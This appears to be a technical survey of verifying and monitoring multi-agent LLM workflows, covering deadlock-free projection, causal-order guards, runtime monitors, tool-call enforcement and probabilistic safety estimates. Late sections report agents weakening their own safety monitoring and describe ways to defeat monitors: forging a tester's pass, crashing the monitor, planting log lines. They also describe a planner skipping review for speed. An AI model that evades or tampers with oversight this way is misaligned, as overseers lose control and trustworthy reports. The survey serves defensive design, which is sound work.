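Bollig and colleagues proved that the local programs do what the workflow describes. The programs can produce every run that the workflow allows and, if one ignores the announcements, every complete run of the programs is one that the workflow allows. It follows that the team can't deadlock. From any point, a run can still reach a state where every participant has finished and every message has arrived.

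The difficult part of the proof concerns agents that reach the next part of the workflow at different times. In the example, the planner may send the plan to the executor before the reviewer has opened it. The proof has to show that the agents that have moved on can't leave the others stuck in the review.

The key step, which Bollig and colleagues call the Zipper lemma, shows that the team can always complete the earlier part, no matter how much of the later part it has started. An agent moves on only after finishing its share of the earlier part, including sending all its messages. The agents still in the earlier part are therefore waiting only for messages that are already in a queue or that must come from one another. They can't be waiting in a circle, because the earlier part is a smaller workflow for which the proof has already ruled this out. They also can't mistake a message from the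 later part for one from the earlier part, because each queue delivers messages in the order they were sent.

The Lean proof checker has verified all of these results. As with MongoDB's protocol, however, the proofs cover a mathematical description, not the program that people run. ZipperGen's Python code follows the description closely, but it is new, and ZipperGen's *Python DSL and runtime for structured multi-agent coordination* lists an alpha release. ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents* also describes software features that the language in the theorem lacks, namely parallel branches and decisions based on the latest state an agent has heard about.

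### A planner that writes the workflow

Planning can itself be an opaque action in a ZipperGen workflow. When the run reaches that action, ZipperGen does the following:

1. It gives a language model the job description, the input values, the names of the available workers, the actions they can perform and the rules of the language.
2. The model writes a complete workflow.
3. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax and types, and whether each value is available where a step needs it.
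4. It projects the workflow, gives each worker its own thread and queues, and runs the local programs.
5. The new workflow returns one value to the workflow that asked for it.

By default, the model can only arrange the supplied actions in a fixed sequence. The designer can also allow branches, loops and new actions. The generated workflow is written in the same language, so the same guarantee against deadlock applies.

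Each generated workflow runs in its own scope, so its workers can't read the outer workflow's variables or send messages to the outer workflow's participants. This makes a change of roles much cleaner than a typical takeover, because the new workflow starts with empty queues and every message in it has arrived by the time it finishes. A "passed" message can't be left waiting for a committer that has since lost its role, as could happen when one separately checked protocol replaced another.

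For the team of four, A could write a workflow in which B codes and C tests, followed by one in which they swap. But the new workflow has a separate scope, so it has no access to the team's history. If the first workflow returns patch 7 untested, the second may assign B to test it, even though B wrote it. The designer therefore has to pass the list of authors along with the patch.

### Valid workflows with wrong answers

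Bollig and colleagues tested runtime planning with a small arithmetic problem. A model had to write a workflow in which three calculator workers together computed

(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x)

for x = 2 or x = 3. The answer for x = 2 is −7. For x = 3 the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the answer to the whole expression as 0 in that case. The workflow therefore needed a branch. Each model had five runs per value of x, with up to eight attempts per run, and after a rejected attempt it saw the error message.

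| Model | Runs | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow every time, but four of its ten answers were wrong. All the wrong answers in the test came from x = 3, which GPT-4.1 got right in only one of five runs. Its faulty workflows set only the division to 0, instead of the whole expression, and so returned −10. GPT-4.1 mini never wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt but gave more correct answers in the end.

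Ten runs per model are too few to rank the models, and all six are old. Current models probably make far fewer syntax errors. The test is more useful for showing which mistakes the checks can catch. ZipperGen rejected every workflow from the three weakest models before any of it ran, so those failures did no harm. GPT-4.1's faulty workflows computed the wrong result, but ZipperGen couldn't reject them because their coordination, messages and types were all correct.

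A generated workflow for the team of four could likewise have D merge a patch before C tests it. The team wouldn't deadlock, but it would break the tested merge property. Since the whole workflow is one short text, an ordinary program could reject any workflow with a merge outside the branch for a passing test. Projection would then keep the test before the merge in the running team. Supplying only a merge action that checks for a recorded pass would be safer still, because it would block an untested merge whatever workflow the model writes.

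The order of steps also matters in the review example. The executor starts work while the reviewer is still reading, so a critique can change the summary but can't stop a harmful plan. If the reviewer is meant to approve plans, the workflow should send the plan to the executor only after approval.

### Endless loops, lost workers and outside effects

The theorem covers only runs that end. It assumes that every loop eventually stops and every opaque action eventually returns. The loop in which B's patches keep failing C's tests therefore counts as free of deadlock, because the next patch might pass.

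A designer can limit the number of attempts. In another example from Bollig and colleagues, two language models discuss a medical diagnosis until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they haven't agreed by then, the workflow returns "unknown". The limit depends on an ordinary function that adds one to a counter in each round. The theorem doesn't cover that function, and the limit doesn't help if one of the models never answers.

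The theorem also doesn't cover crashes or takeovers in the middle of a workflow. If the executor crashes, the orchestrator waits forever for its result. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that never return, or that return too late, to future work. ZipperGen can record messages, decisions and results in a database, then replay them after a restart and continue. This helps when the whole system goes down, but it doesn't replace a single stuck agent. It also doesn't seem to prevent a repeated payment if the system crashes between making a payment and recording it.

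A designer could still write some takeovers as ordinary branches. D's merge action would return "timed out" after ten minutes, and D would own the decision about what happens next. If the action timed out, D's local program would send the patch to E to merge. The theorem would cover this workflow, because D's local program is ordinary code that keeps running while the language model stalls. The branch wouldn't help if the machine running D's program failed. The abandoned call might also reach the codebase after E has taken over, so the codebase would have to check epochs as before.

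The designer must also name each generated workflow's workers in advance. The model can decide what each of three calculators does, but it can't add a fourth if the job is larger than expected. This keeps projection simple, but a team that can start new helpers freely needs a different method, such as the proofs based on counting helpers.

Finally, a separate scope doesn't limit the workers' effects on the outside world. If the designer allows an action that sends emails or edits files, its effects remain after the workflow ends. Two workers could also deadlock without sending any message, for example if each has an action that waits for the other to create a file. The theorem assumes that actions always return, which would be false in this case.

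### Checking that each step has what it needs

ZipperGen checks that each step receives a value of the right type, but not that the value contains the information the step needs. *Lean4Agent* partly addresses this problem by attaching preconditions and postconditions to each step, in addition to its basic checks of the workflow's structure. A precondition might require a list of failing tests, and a postcondition might specify a patch that addresses them. Lean then checks that the postconditions of earlier steps cover everything that later steps require.

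These checks rest on the explicit assumption that a language model can fulfil a step's postconditions if the preconditions hold. A model can still fail at such a step, so a workflow that passes the checks is consistent but may produce bad work.

One workflow that failed the check started every step with an empty context, although its instructions referred to what earlier steps had found. Reassigning a role can easily cause the same error. If E takes over a step from D, and the instructions refer to something only D has read, the step's precondition no longer holds. *Lean4Agent* checks one planned workflow at a time, so it would find this error only if the designer added the takeover to the workflow.

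To test whether consistency matters in practice, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. On each of two benchmarks, they used five other models to run three workflows that passed and three that failed, then compared the results.

| Average over five models | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
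| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

The average difference is 11.94 points, but with only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of it. A smaller experiment is more convincing because it changed only the fault that the check had found. When the researchers gave the steps of one failing workflow access to earlier context, GPT-5.2's success rate on the programming problems rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

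A language model writes the conditions, so they may also be wrong. The researchers checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors (2.47%). Correcting the errors didn't change whether any workflow passed. The same error rate might still be unacceptable if a safety property, rather than a quality check, depended on one of those conditions.

A related tool, LeanEvolve, examines a run of a workflow that passed, tries to find the step that went wrong and rewrites it. This added 7.47 points on the programming problems. However, the rewritten workflow retried the same problem after LeanEvolve had received its test results, so part of the gain may come from having another attempt.

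In other systems, "verified" refers to much weaker checks. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) builds a new team of agents for each task and can rebuild part of it during the run if the original division of work was flawed. Before the team starts, Meta-Agent checks that each agent's code is well formed, and a second language model simulates the agent on sample inputs and judges the results. During the run, a verifier checks each output before the next agent can use it. These checks can find poor work that ZipperGen would accept, but they offer no proof because a verifier model can be wrong. However, the agents form a graph without cycles, so they cannot wait for each other in a circle.

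### Why an agent would follow the workflow

An owned decision gives one participant power over the others. In the review example, the planner decides whether its own plan needs a review. If the planner's instructions reward it for finishing quickly, it may never ask for one. Even then, the run would follow the workflow exactly and the theorem would hold.

In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) present a choreographic language for studying such choices. They point out that a choreography specifies how participants interact but not why any of them would take part. Pact adds three constructs. A participant can make a free choice, such as what price to charge. It can also declare which outcomes it cares about, but not how much, since a negotiator would be unlikely to reveal that honestly. Finally, the program can mark facts that no participant controls, such as the quality of a book,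 and each participant has its own beliefs about them. These constructs turn a protocol into a game that a program can analyse.

In their example, a seller knows the quality of a book and a buyer sees only the price. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of high quality, so a seller who expects this charges a high price for any book. A buyer who takes the seller's reasoning into account treats the price as a weaker signal, so the chance of accepting depends less on it. The program computes this by having each side simulate the other to a chosen depth. It reproduces part of a well-known result in economics, the market for lemons, in which buyers who can't judge quality learn to distrust sellers' signals.

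Gopinathan and colleagues still have to define Pact's semantics formally and prove that its translation into games is correct. Pact's analysis also depends on beliefs about each participant's preferences, which are hard to state when the participant is a language model. But designers can ask the same question without Pact whenever a workflow lets an agent make a decision about its own work. In the review example, they could let the reviewer decide which plans need a full review. This would take more of a person's time, because the reviewer would have to receive every plan.

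## Monitoring agents that each see only part of the run

A ZipperGen workflow can let D, the committer, decide whether to merge a patch, but D can use only the information that has reached it. A runtime monitor that checks this decision is similarly limited because it can observe only the run so far, and often only part of it.

### What a finite run can settle

A monitor's verdict on a property is "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "not yet known" otherwise. Once D merges an untested patch, the verdict on tested merge is permanently "false". Until then it is "not yet known", because D's next patch could be merged untested. Conversely, a monitor can confirm the claim that D will merge at least one patch, but can never refute it.

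A monitor can't refute the completion property however long it runs, because an open task might still finish, and it can't confirm the property, because a new task might open and never finish. A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. No finite continuation settles completion, so it isn't monitorable.

Real runs end, so ContrAgent, the tool in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), splits "not yet known" according to whether the property would hold if the run stopped now. If the rule is that every request needs a response, an unanswered request makes the rule currently false but still open, and it counts as a failure only if the session ends that way. This works for grading finished runs, but it comes too late for a stuck task. A deadline is more useful there, because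 "every task finishes within 500 steps" becomes false as soon as a task exceeds the limit, while the orchestration layer can still intervene.

### What stopping a program can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that follow a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a policy, and proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof starts from the fact that such a monitor observes only a single run, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. This excludes policies such as "B's password has no influence on what D writes", which depends on what D would have written if the password had been different. The monitor also can't allow a violation because later steps might repair it, since the program might stop before they happen. So once a run breaks the policy, every continuation of it must break the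 policy too. Finally, the monitor must act after finitely many steps, so each violation must occur at a definite point in the run. Together these conditions define a safety property.

A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties by stopping the team. "No patch waits more than ten minutes for a test" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but a patch can still pass the limit after the team is stopped. Schneider notes that a limit counted in program steps is enforceable, since a stopped program takes no more steps. A monitor can prevent D from merging but can't make D answer. A monitor that can also insert actions can enforce more. For example, it could carry out a takeover by giving D's work to E when D has been silent too long.

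Schneider writes policies as security automata, which are state machines that reject any step for which they have no transition. An automaton for the tested-merge policy, for example, has no transition for merging a patch without a recorded test pass. Several automata can run side by side to enforce all their policies, so a designer can add a rule without changing the existing ones.

### A failure still in transit

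Schneider's monitor observes every step of its target. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) deals with agents that each see only part of the run. The logic extends ZipperGen so that a guard, the condition for a branch or loop, can refer to what the deciding agent can know about other agents' past actions.

Bollig's main example is a code review, which fits the team in our running example if we add a security agent, S. B sends patch 7 to C for testing and to S for a scan, then proposes the merge to D. The required tests pass, and C reports this to D but continues with some extra checks. One of these fails, and C sends a second report, which is still in transit when D decides whether to merge. A monitor with a log of all events sorted by time would block the merge, but D doesn't have such a log.

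What D can know depends on causal order. One event comes causally before another if the same agent performed both and performed it first, if it is the sending of a message and the other is the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such links leads from it to the other. No chain leads from C's failed check to D's decision, so the failure doesn't come causally before the decision, even though it happened first.

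Agents can track causal order with vector clocks. Each agent keeps a counter for every agent, including itself, adds one to its own counter at each event, and attaches all the counters to every message it sends. The recipient compares each counter it receives with its own copy, keeps the higher value, and then adds one to its own counter. The table lists the counters in the order B, C, S, D. S's three events are receiving the patch, clearing it and reporting to D.

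| Event | Latest status of C that the agent can know | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| C1: C receives patch 7 | pending | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| C2: the required tests pass | passed | 1, 2, 0, 0 |
| C3: C starts extra checks | checking | 1, 3, 0, 0 |
| C4: C reports the pass to D | checking | 1, 4, 0, 0 |
| C5: an extra check fails | failed | 1, 5, 0, 0 |
| C6: C reports the failure to D | failed | 1, 6, 0, 0 |
| D1: D receives the report of the pass | checking | 1, 4, 0, 1 |
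| D2: D receives the report from S | checking | 2, 4, 3, 2 |
| D3: D receives the proposal from B | checking | 3, 4, 3, 3 |
| D4: D decides | checking | 3, 4, 3, 4 |

When D decides, its counter for C is 4, so C4 is the latest event of C that D can take into account.

### Evaluating the merge guard by hand

D merges only if all four of the guard's conditions hold. "@C" means "at C's latest event in D's causal past", and "S" between two conditions means "since".

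- @C.patch = patch
- @S.patch = patch
- @C((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
- @S((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)

The first two hold because C and S both examined patch 7, which is also the patch in B's proposal.

A formula "φ S ψ" holds if ψ was true at some event in the agent's history and φ has been true at every event since. We can check the third condition by going backwards from C4. The status is "checking" at C4 and C3, which is neither "failed" nor "pending", and "passed" at C2, so the condition holds. The simpler condition "status = passed" would be false at C4, even though no check had failed by then. The fourth condition also holds, because S cleared the patch and then only reported it, so D merges.

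If the second report had arrived in time, C's latest visible event would be C6, with status "failed", and the guard would block the merge. When C moves on to another patch, it sets its status to "pending", which keeps an old pass from counting for the new patch.

C can update the truth of "φ S ψ" at each event from the formula's previous value, so D doesn't need C's history to work it out. The formula is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the formula was true at C's previous event. It is false at C1, true from C2 to C4 and false afterwards. Every message carries the sender's clock, these true-or-false values and any variables used in the guards. The recipient updates its information about an agent only if the message has a higher counter for that agent than the recipient already has, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information.

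### What the theorem promises

Bollig proved that the value an agent computes for a guard always matches the guard's meaning under causal order, and the Lean proof checker has verified the proof. The theorem is about what D can know, so it doesn't guarantee that the patch is good. D merged patch 7 after a check had failed, but according to the theorem, D evaluated its guard correctly. Even the tested merge property holds, because the patch passed its required tests.

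A designer who wants late failures to count needs a different protocol. D could request a final answer from C before merging, and C could wait until the merge is over to start any new checks. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and D waits forever if C has crashed.

The theorem also assumes that each agent's monitor keeps its state from one event to the next and that messages carry this state unchanged. Its proof, like ZipperGen's other proofs, doesn't cover the Python code.

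The monitor adds little overhead. For the code-review guard, it takes about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, not counting the time to encode and send its data, while a language model call usually takes seconds. The monitor also adds 1.2 KB to each message. The added data grows with the team because each message carries information about every agent. In a scaling test with 16 conditions, it rose from 1.1 KB for two agents to 17 KB for 32.

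Language models can write such guards, with some risk of subtle errors. Bollig had GPT-6 Astra write two workflows, three times each, and all six final versions worked. But in one run, the model first put "since" outside the "@" operator, so the guard checked the wrong agent's history. The tests the model had written exposed the mistake.

### Clocks for a changing team

Bollig's logic assumes a fixed set of agents. A vector clock needs a counter for each agent, so every new helper needs an identifier that no other agent has used. Removing a counter is harder, because every active agent must first learn that the counter's agent has gone. Almeida, Baquero and Fonte point out in *Interval Tree Clocks* that a single unreachable agent can block the removal. A team that starts 1,000 short-lived helpers and never removes counters ends up attaching over 1,000 counters to every message. Bollig notes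 that the clock can leave out agents that no guard mentions, but this doesn't help if helpers do the testing.

Almeida and colleagues replace the counters with shares of the interval from 0 to 1. An agent that starts a helper gives it part of its own share, and a helper that finishes can pass its share to any other agent. Each agent also records a height for every part of the interval. At each event, it raises the height of some part of its own share. When it receives a message, it compares its heights with the sender's and keeps the higher one for each part of the interval.

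Suppose A starts a helper, H, and H starts its own helper, K. The last column gives the heights for the left half, the third quarter and the last quarter.

| Step | Shares afterwards | Heights recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A starts H | A: left half; H: right half | both 0, 0, 0 |
| A performs an event | A: left half | A: 1, 0, 0 |
| H performs an event | H: right half | H: 0, 1, 1 |
| H starts K | H: third quarter; K: last quarter | both 0, 1, 1 |
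| K performs an event | K: last quarter | K: 0, 1, 2 |
| K ends and joins H | H: right half | H: 0, 1, 2 |
| H performs an event | H: right half | H: 0, 2, 2 |

One record comes before another if none of its heights is greater and at least one is smaller. A's record (1, 0, 0) is higher in the first position and K's record (0, 1, 2) is higher in the other two, so neither event is in the other's past. H's last event raises only the third quarter. This makes the right half level again, so the record is as short as it was before K existed.

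In a simulation with 128 members that kept splitting and merging, interval tree clock records averaged just under 2,900 bytes. A vector clock with globally unique identifiers needs 2,560 bytes for the same number of members, so interval tree clocks save no space at that size. They are also harder to implement, but their records needn't keep growing with every member that has ever existed. According to *Causality is Graphically Simple* (2020), the designers of the Cassandra database tried both methods but settled on ordinary timestamps, which can lose updates.

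When E takes over from D, the orchestration layer should give E a new share of the interval. If E uses D's share while D is still working, both agents raise the same part of the interval, and one of two unrelated events may appear to come before the other. If D really has crashed, its share is lost, but the interval can be split again as often as necessary.

### Rules that apply to any agent

Interval tree clocks keep events in order, but the merge guard also refers to C by name. If E replaces C as tester and then finds a failure, the guard still reads C's last status, which may be a pass and will never change again.

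The rule has to cover whichever agent holds the role. First-order temporal logic does this with variables that stand for any agent or patch:

- G (tested(x, p) ⇒ ¬O wrote(x, p))
- G (merged(x, p) ⇒ (¬removed(x) S appointed(x)))

Both rules apply to every agent x and patch p, and O means "at some point so far". The first is the independent tester property with the history included. The second allows a merge only by an agent that the orchestration layer has appointed as committer and hasn't removed since. Because the rules use variables, neither needs rewriting when a helper joins. Otherwise, a designer would have to add a rule for each new agent, and the monitor wouldn't cover that agent until then.

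*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five general rules and tests them on recorded runs with MonPoly, an existing monitor. The rules require approval before an agent deletes data, switches off protections, makes payments, sends data out or controls devices. The recordings came mainly from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of attacks that combine individually harmless tool calls into a harmful chain.

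| Recorded runs | Share that the rules flagged |
|---|---|
| 483 STAC attack chains | 71.8% |
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| 123 harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |

The rules flagged almost a third of harmless runs, which is far too many for automatic blocking. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the recordings, which almost never include approvals. A rule that requires approval before payment therefore flags almost every payment, as a list of keywords would.

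Rules about where a payee's details came from did better, because the recordings contained that information. But attackers could also write to the recordings. One planted line made a simple version of these rules miss 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the specific lookup that produced them stopped the attack without flagging more harmless runs.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that future recordings should include. For a team that reassigns roles, the log should at least record the acting agent's identity and epoch with every action, because both rules above depend on a reliable record of who did what.

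### Checking calls before they run

A monitor can prevent harm only if it can hold back an action while checking it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent starts a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, make the agent ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider.

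AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs from a coding agent and prevented all violations in eight self-driving scenarios. With AgentSpec, a household robot carried out none of its hazardous instructions, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Each check takes milliseconds. These results are probably better than a new user would get, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. When OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote the rules, they caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

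*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks the order of tool calls while the model is still writing the next one. A rule might require a customer-service agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. An SMT solver checks whether the new call satisfies the rules, given the calls so far. If it doesn't, the model has to write a different one.

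| | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

On open-weight models, the average share of runs that followed the rules was 38% without protection, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The 100% follows from Agent-C's design, because it blocks every call that would break the rules. Completed tasks also increased. After blocking a call, Agent-C gives the model feedback and another attempt, so the agent can continue in another way, as with TraceFix's filter. However, Agent-C assumes a fixed set of tools, so a role change that brings new tools may need new rules.

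*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, which connects several monitors to the same system. It gives each monitor only the information it needs and translates the monitor's answer into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error". One test combined a monitor for the order of actions with another for the contents and destination of reports. Each monitor alone let through two of the six unsafe requests, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. The test shows that the monitors can work together, but its few hand-written cases don't show how often they would fail in practice. AgenticRV could in principle also include monitors that learn the probability of a violation, but Ferrando hasn't tried this. One monitor adds about 0.28 milliseconds to a tool call, and eight add 0.87.

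In a second test by Ferrando, the rule required each report to have an approval for the same incident. When the monitor no longer received the incident's identifier, it let through a report about incident B based on an approval for incident A. When it received the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. No monitor can judge two runs correctly if it receives the same information from both but they require different answers.

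AgenticRV guarantees prevention only if every effect passes through a checkpoint and the system handles requests one at a time. Suppose a rule allows one merge per approval, and agents D and E both request a merge under the same approval. If the monitor checks both requests before either merge finishes, it may permit both. The orchestration layer therefore has to finish or reject one merge before it checks the next.

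### Handing over the monitor's state

Monitors need replacing too, for example when their machine fails or the designer changes a rule. A new monitor that starts with an empty memory can block allowed actions or allow forbidden ones. With no record that patch 7 has passed, the tested merge monitor blocks it, which is annoying but safe. The independent tester monitor lets B test patch 7 because it has no record that B wrote it. Starting with an empty memory is dangerous whenever a rule forbids something because of an earlier event.

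For this reason, Ferrando warns against resetting a monitor after every rejection. A reset can erase the record that a permission was withdrawn as well as the record that one was granted. Bollig's logic has a similar problem, because it treats any condition about an agent that D has never heard from as false. If D has never heard from C, "C has reported a failure" is false, so "C has not reported a failure" is true. If E then takes over from D with no information about C, a guard that checks only that C has not reported a failure would let E merge anything. The merge guard above is safer because it requires a visible pass.

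The orchestration layer should keep the events in its log, and a new monitor should replay them before it gives any verdicts. Replaying the log also works when the rule has changed and the old monitor never stored what the new one needs. Before the switch, the designer can run both monitors on the same log and compare their decisions, including any timeouts. Permissions should also carry an epoch, because the old monitor may still be running and approving requests.

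### Corrections that arrive late

A monitor that can't block an action can still correct it afterwards, but late corrections can make things worse. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this in a simple mathematical model. Agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs while a verifier pushes them towards the truth, based on the error they had some rounds ago. In the limiting case where agents otherwise keep their error, each round follows

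xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − βxₜ₋δ

where x is the error, β is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in rounds. The error dies out only if β is below 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2)). That limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two and about 0.28 for five.

Suppose corrections have a delay of two rounds and a strength of 1, and the error has been 1 for three rounds. The next errors are 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4 and −7. The correction continues after the error reaches zero, so the error overshoots in alternating directions, by more each time. With a strength of 0.3, the error shrinks toward zero.

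The evidence from language models is weak. The abstract of the June version, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), reported that experiments confirmed the oscillations and that checking facts against evidence eliminated them, but Itkin's September revision withdraws both claims. In an exploratory analysis where a program computed the corrections to the models' numerical estimates, five of six models varied more when the delay was longer. A study with 400 factual questions didn't settle whether the delay increased or reduced the variation in errors.

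Beliefs on a number line are also a poor model of a merge, which either happens or doesn't, but a team can overcorrect in a similar way. If the orchestration layer replaces a slow tester and then judges the new tester by reports about the old one's work, it may replace the new tester too. Each correction should therefore include the patch and epoch it refers to, so that the orchestration layer can ignore corrections that are out of date.

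### Keeping monitors out of the agents' reach

Everything so far assumes that the agents can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider points out that a program can defeat a monitor by changing the monitor's state or by acting through a route it doesn't cover. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

The risk is larger for monitors that run alongside the agents. Ferrando notes that limiting what a monitor receives doesn't protect it from malicious code in the same process. In Bollig's design, each agent's messages carry information about the others, so if B can edit the monitor data on its own machine, it can forge a pass from C, and D's guard will accept it. The monitor should therefore run under an account that no agent can access, and C's monitor should sign its results so that D can detect a forgery.

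No role should include permission to change the monitor's rules, because an agent might then gain that permission through an ordinary role change. The orchestration layer should also block risky actions whenever the monitor fails to respond. Otherwise, an agent could bypass the rules by crashing or overloading the monitor.

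## Estimating the chance of failure when the team keeps changing

A rule-based monitor can block an untested merge, but it can't warn that one is becoming likely or estimate how often a patch that passed its tests will still be faulty. Two recent tools, AgentGuard and ProbGuard, estimate probabilities like these from records of an agent's behaviour. Both have been shown to work only with single agents, and their estimates are much harder to trust when a team reassigns roles.

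### A Markov chain for one patch

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each step between them. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose the designer of the team of four has records of many patches and works out how often each step occurred:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Passed | 0.70 |
| Written | Failed | 0.30 |
| Failed | Written again | 0.90 |
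| Failed | Given to a person | 0.10 |
| Passed | Merged and kept | 0.98 |
| Passed | Merged, then reverted as faulty | 0.02 |

Let x be the chance that a written patch ends as a faulty merge. The patch can pass at once and be faulty, or it can fail and be rewritten, after which the chance of a faulty merge is again x. So x = 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.9 × x, which gives x = 0.014 / 0.73, or about 1.9%. A probabilistic model checker solves the same kind of equation for chains with many more states.

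The state "written" covers every attempt at a patch, so the chain is wrong if B's fourth attempt is usually worse than its first. The designer could add the number of attempts to the state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a test for this problem that compares the chain with one that remembers the last two states. In simulations, the paper's combined checks accepted all 30 data sets that came from a true Markov chain and rejected all 15 that came from a process with a longer memory. The paper uses only artificial data, so it doesn't show how often data from real agents would pass.

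### AgentGuard and ProbGuard

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds the model while the agent works. The developer lists the possible states and actions in a file and adds code that reports each step. AgentGuard counts the steps, updates the probabilities and passes the result to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices, such as running the tests, from their uncertain results, such as whether the tests pass.

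Because the model leaves the agent's choices open, Storm computes a best or worst case over all the ways the agent might choose. One of AgentGuard's main queries is the highest possible probability of success. If that is 30%, the agent will probably fail whatever it does, but even if it is 95%, the agent may still fail most of the time by choosing badly. A designer who wants a safety guarantee needs to compute the highest possible probability of failure instead.

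Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a single agent that fixes bugs. In the paper's example, which uses illustrative numbers, the agent forms a hypothesis and then searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. The paper reports no measured accuracy or overhead and leaves support for teams to future work.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; formerly called Pro2Guard) learns a Markov chain before the agent starts work. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no conditions. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Three conditions allow at most eight states. In one set of recorded runs, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 steps, so that transition gets a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard normally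 also adds one imaginary observation to every transition that is physically possible, so that one missing from the records doesn't count as impossible.

During the run, ProbGuard looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on a household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

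| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if safety is below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop if safety is below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if safety is below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop if safety is below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn if safety is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but largely because it stopped the agent from finishing anything. Warnings were a better compromise, although one run in seven was still unsafe.

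Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard warned before every violation. At the 30% threshold it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. At 50% it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives, and at 70% on all of them.

ProbGuard's checks add little time compared with a language model call. It calculates and stores the answer for each state in advance, so a check on the household agent takes under 50 milliseconds instead of about 430. For Apollo, a check takes about 101 milliseconds.

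The models are based on little data. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task, but by their own analysis they needed 185 to 1,016 to estimate a probability to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. A stronger guarantee for the household agent would require between 530 and 100,000 runs. They say they were testing whether the warnings are useful, not certifying the models.

### What a swap does to the estimate

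Suppose E replaces C as tester. E is more lenient and passes 90% of patches, and the team later has to revert 5% of those. The chance of a faulty merge is now 0.9 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.9%, compared with 1.9% before. If the monitor is set to intervene when the chance of avoiding a faulty merge is below 97%, it should now intervene on every new patch. But a chain learned in advance still puts that chance at 98.1%, so a monitor that relies on it won't intervene.

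A model that learns during the run will eventually adjust its estimate to a new tester, but old records slow the adjustment. Suppose C passed 1,000 patches, 20 of them faulty, and E then passed 100, 5 of them faulty. The pooled estimate is 25 / 1,100, or 2.3%, less than half of E's 5%. If the designer discards the old counts at each swap, the model has no estimate when the new tester starts. It may also take weeks to discover that a merge was faulty. The designer can at least use the epochs in the log to separate the data by assignment.

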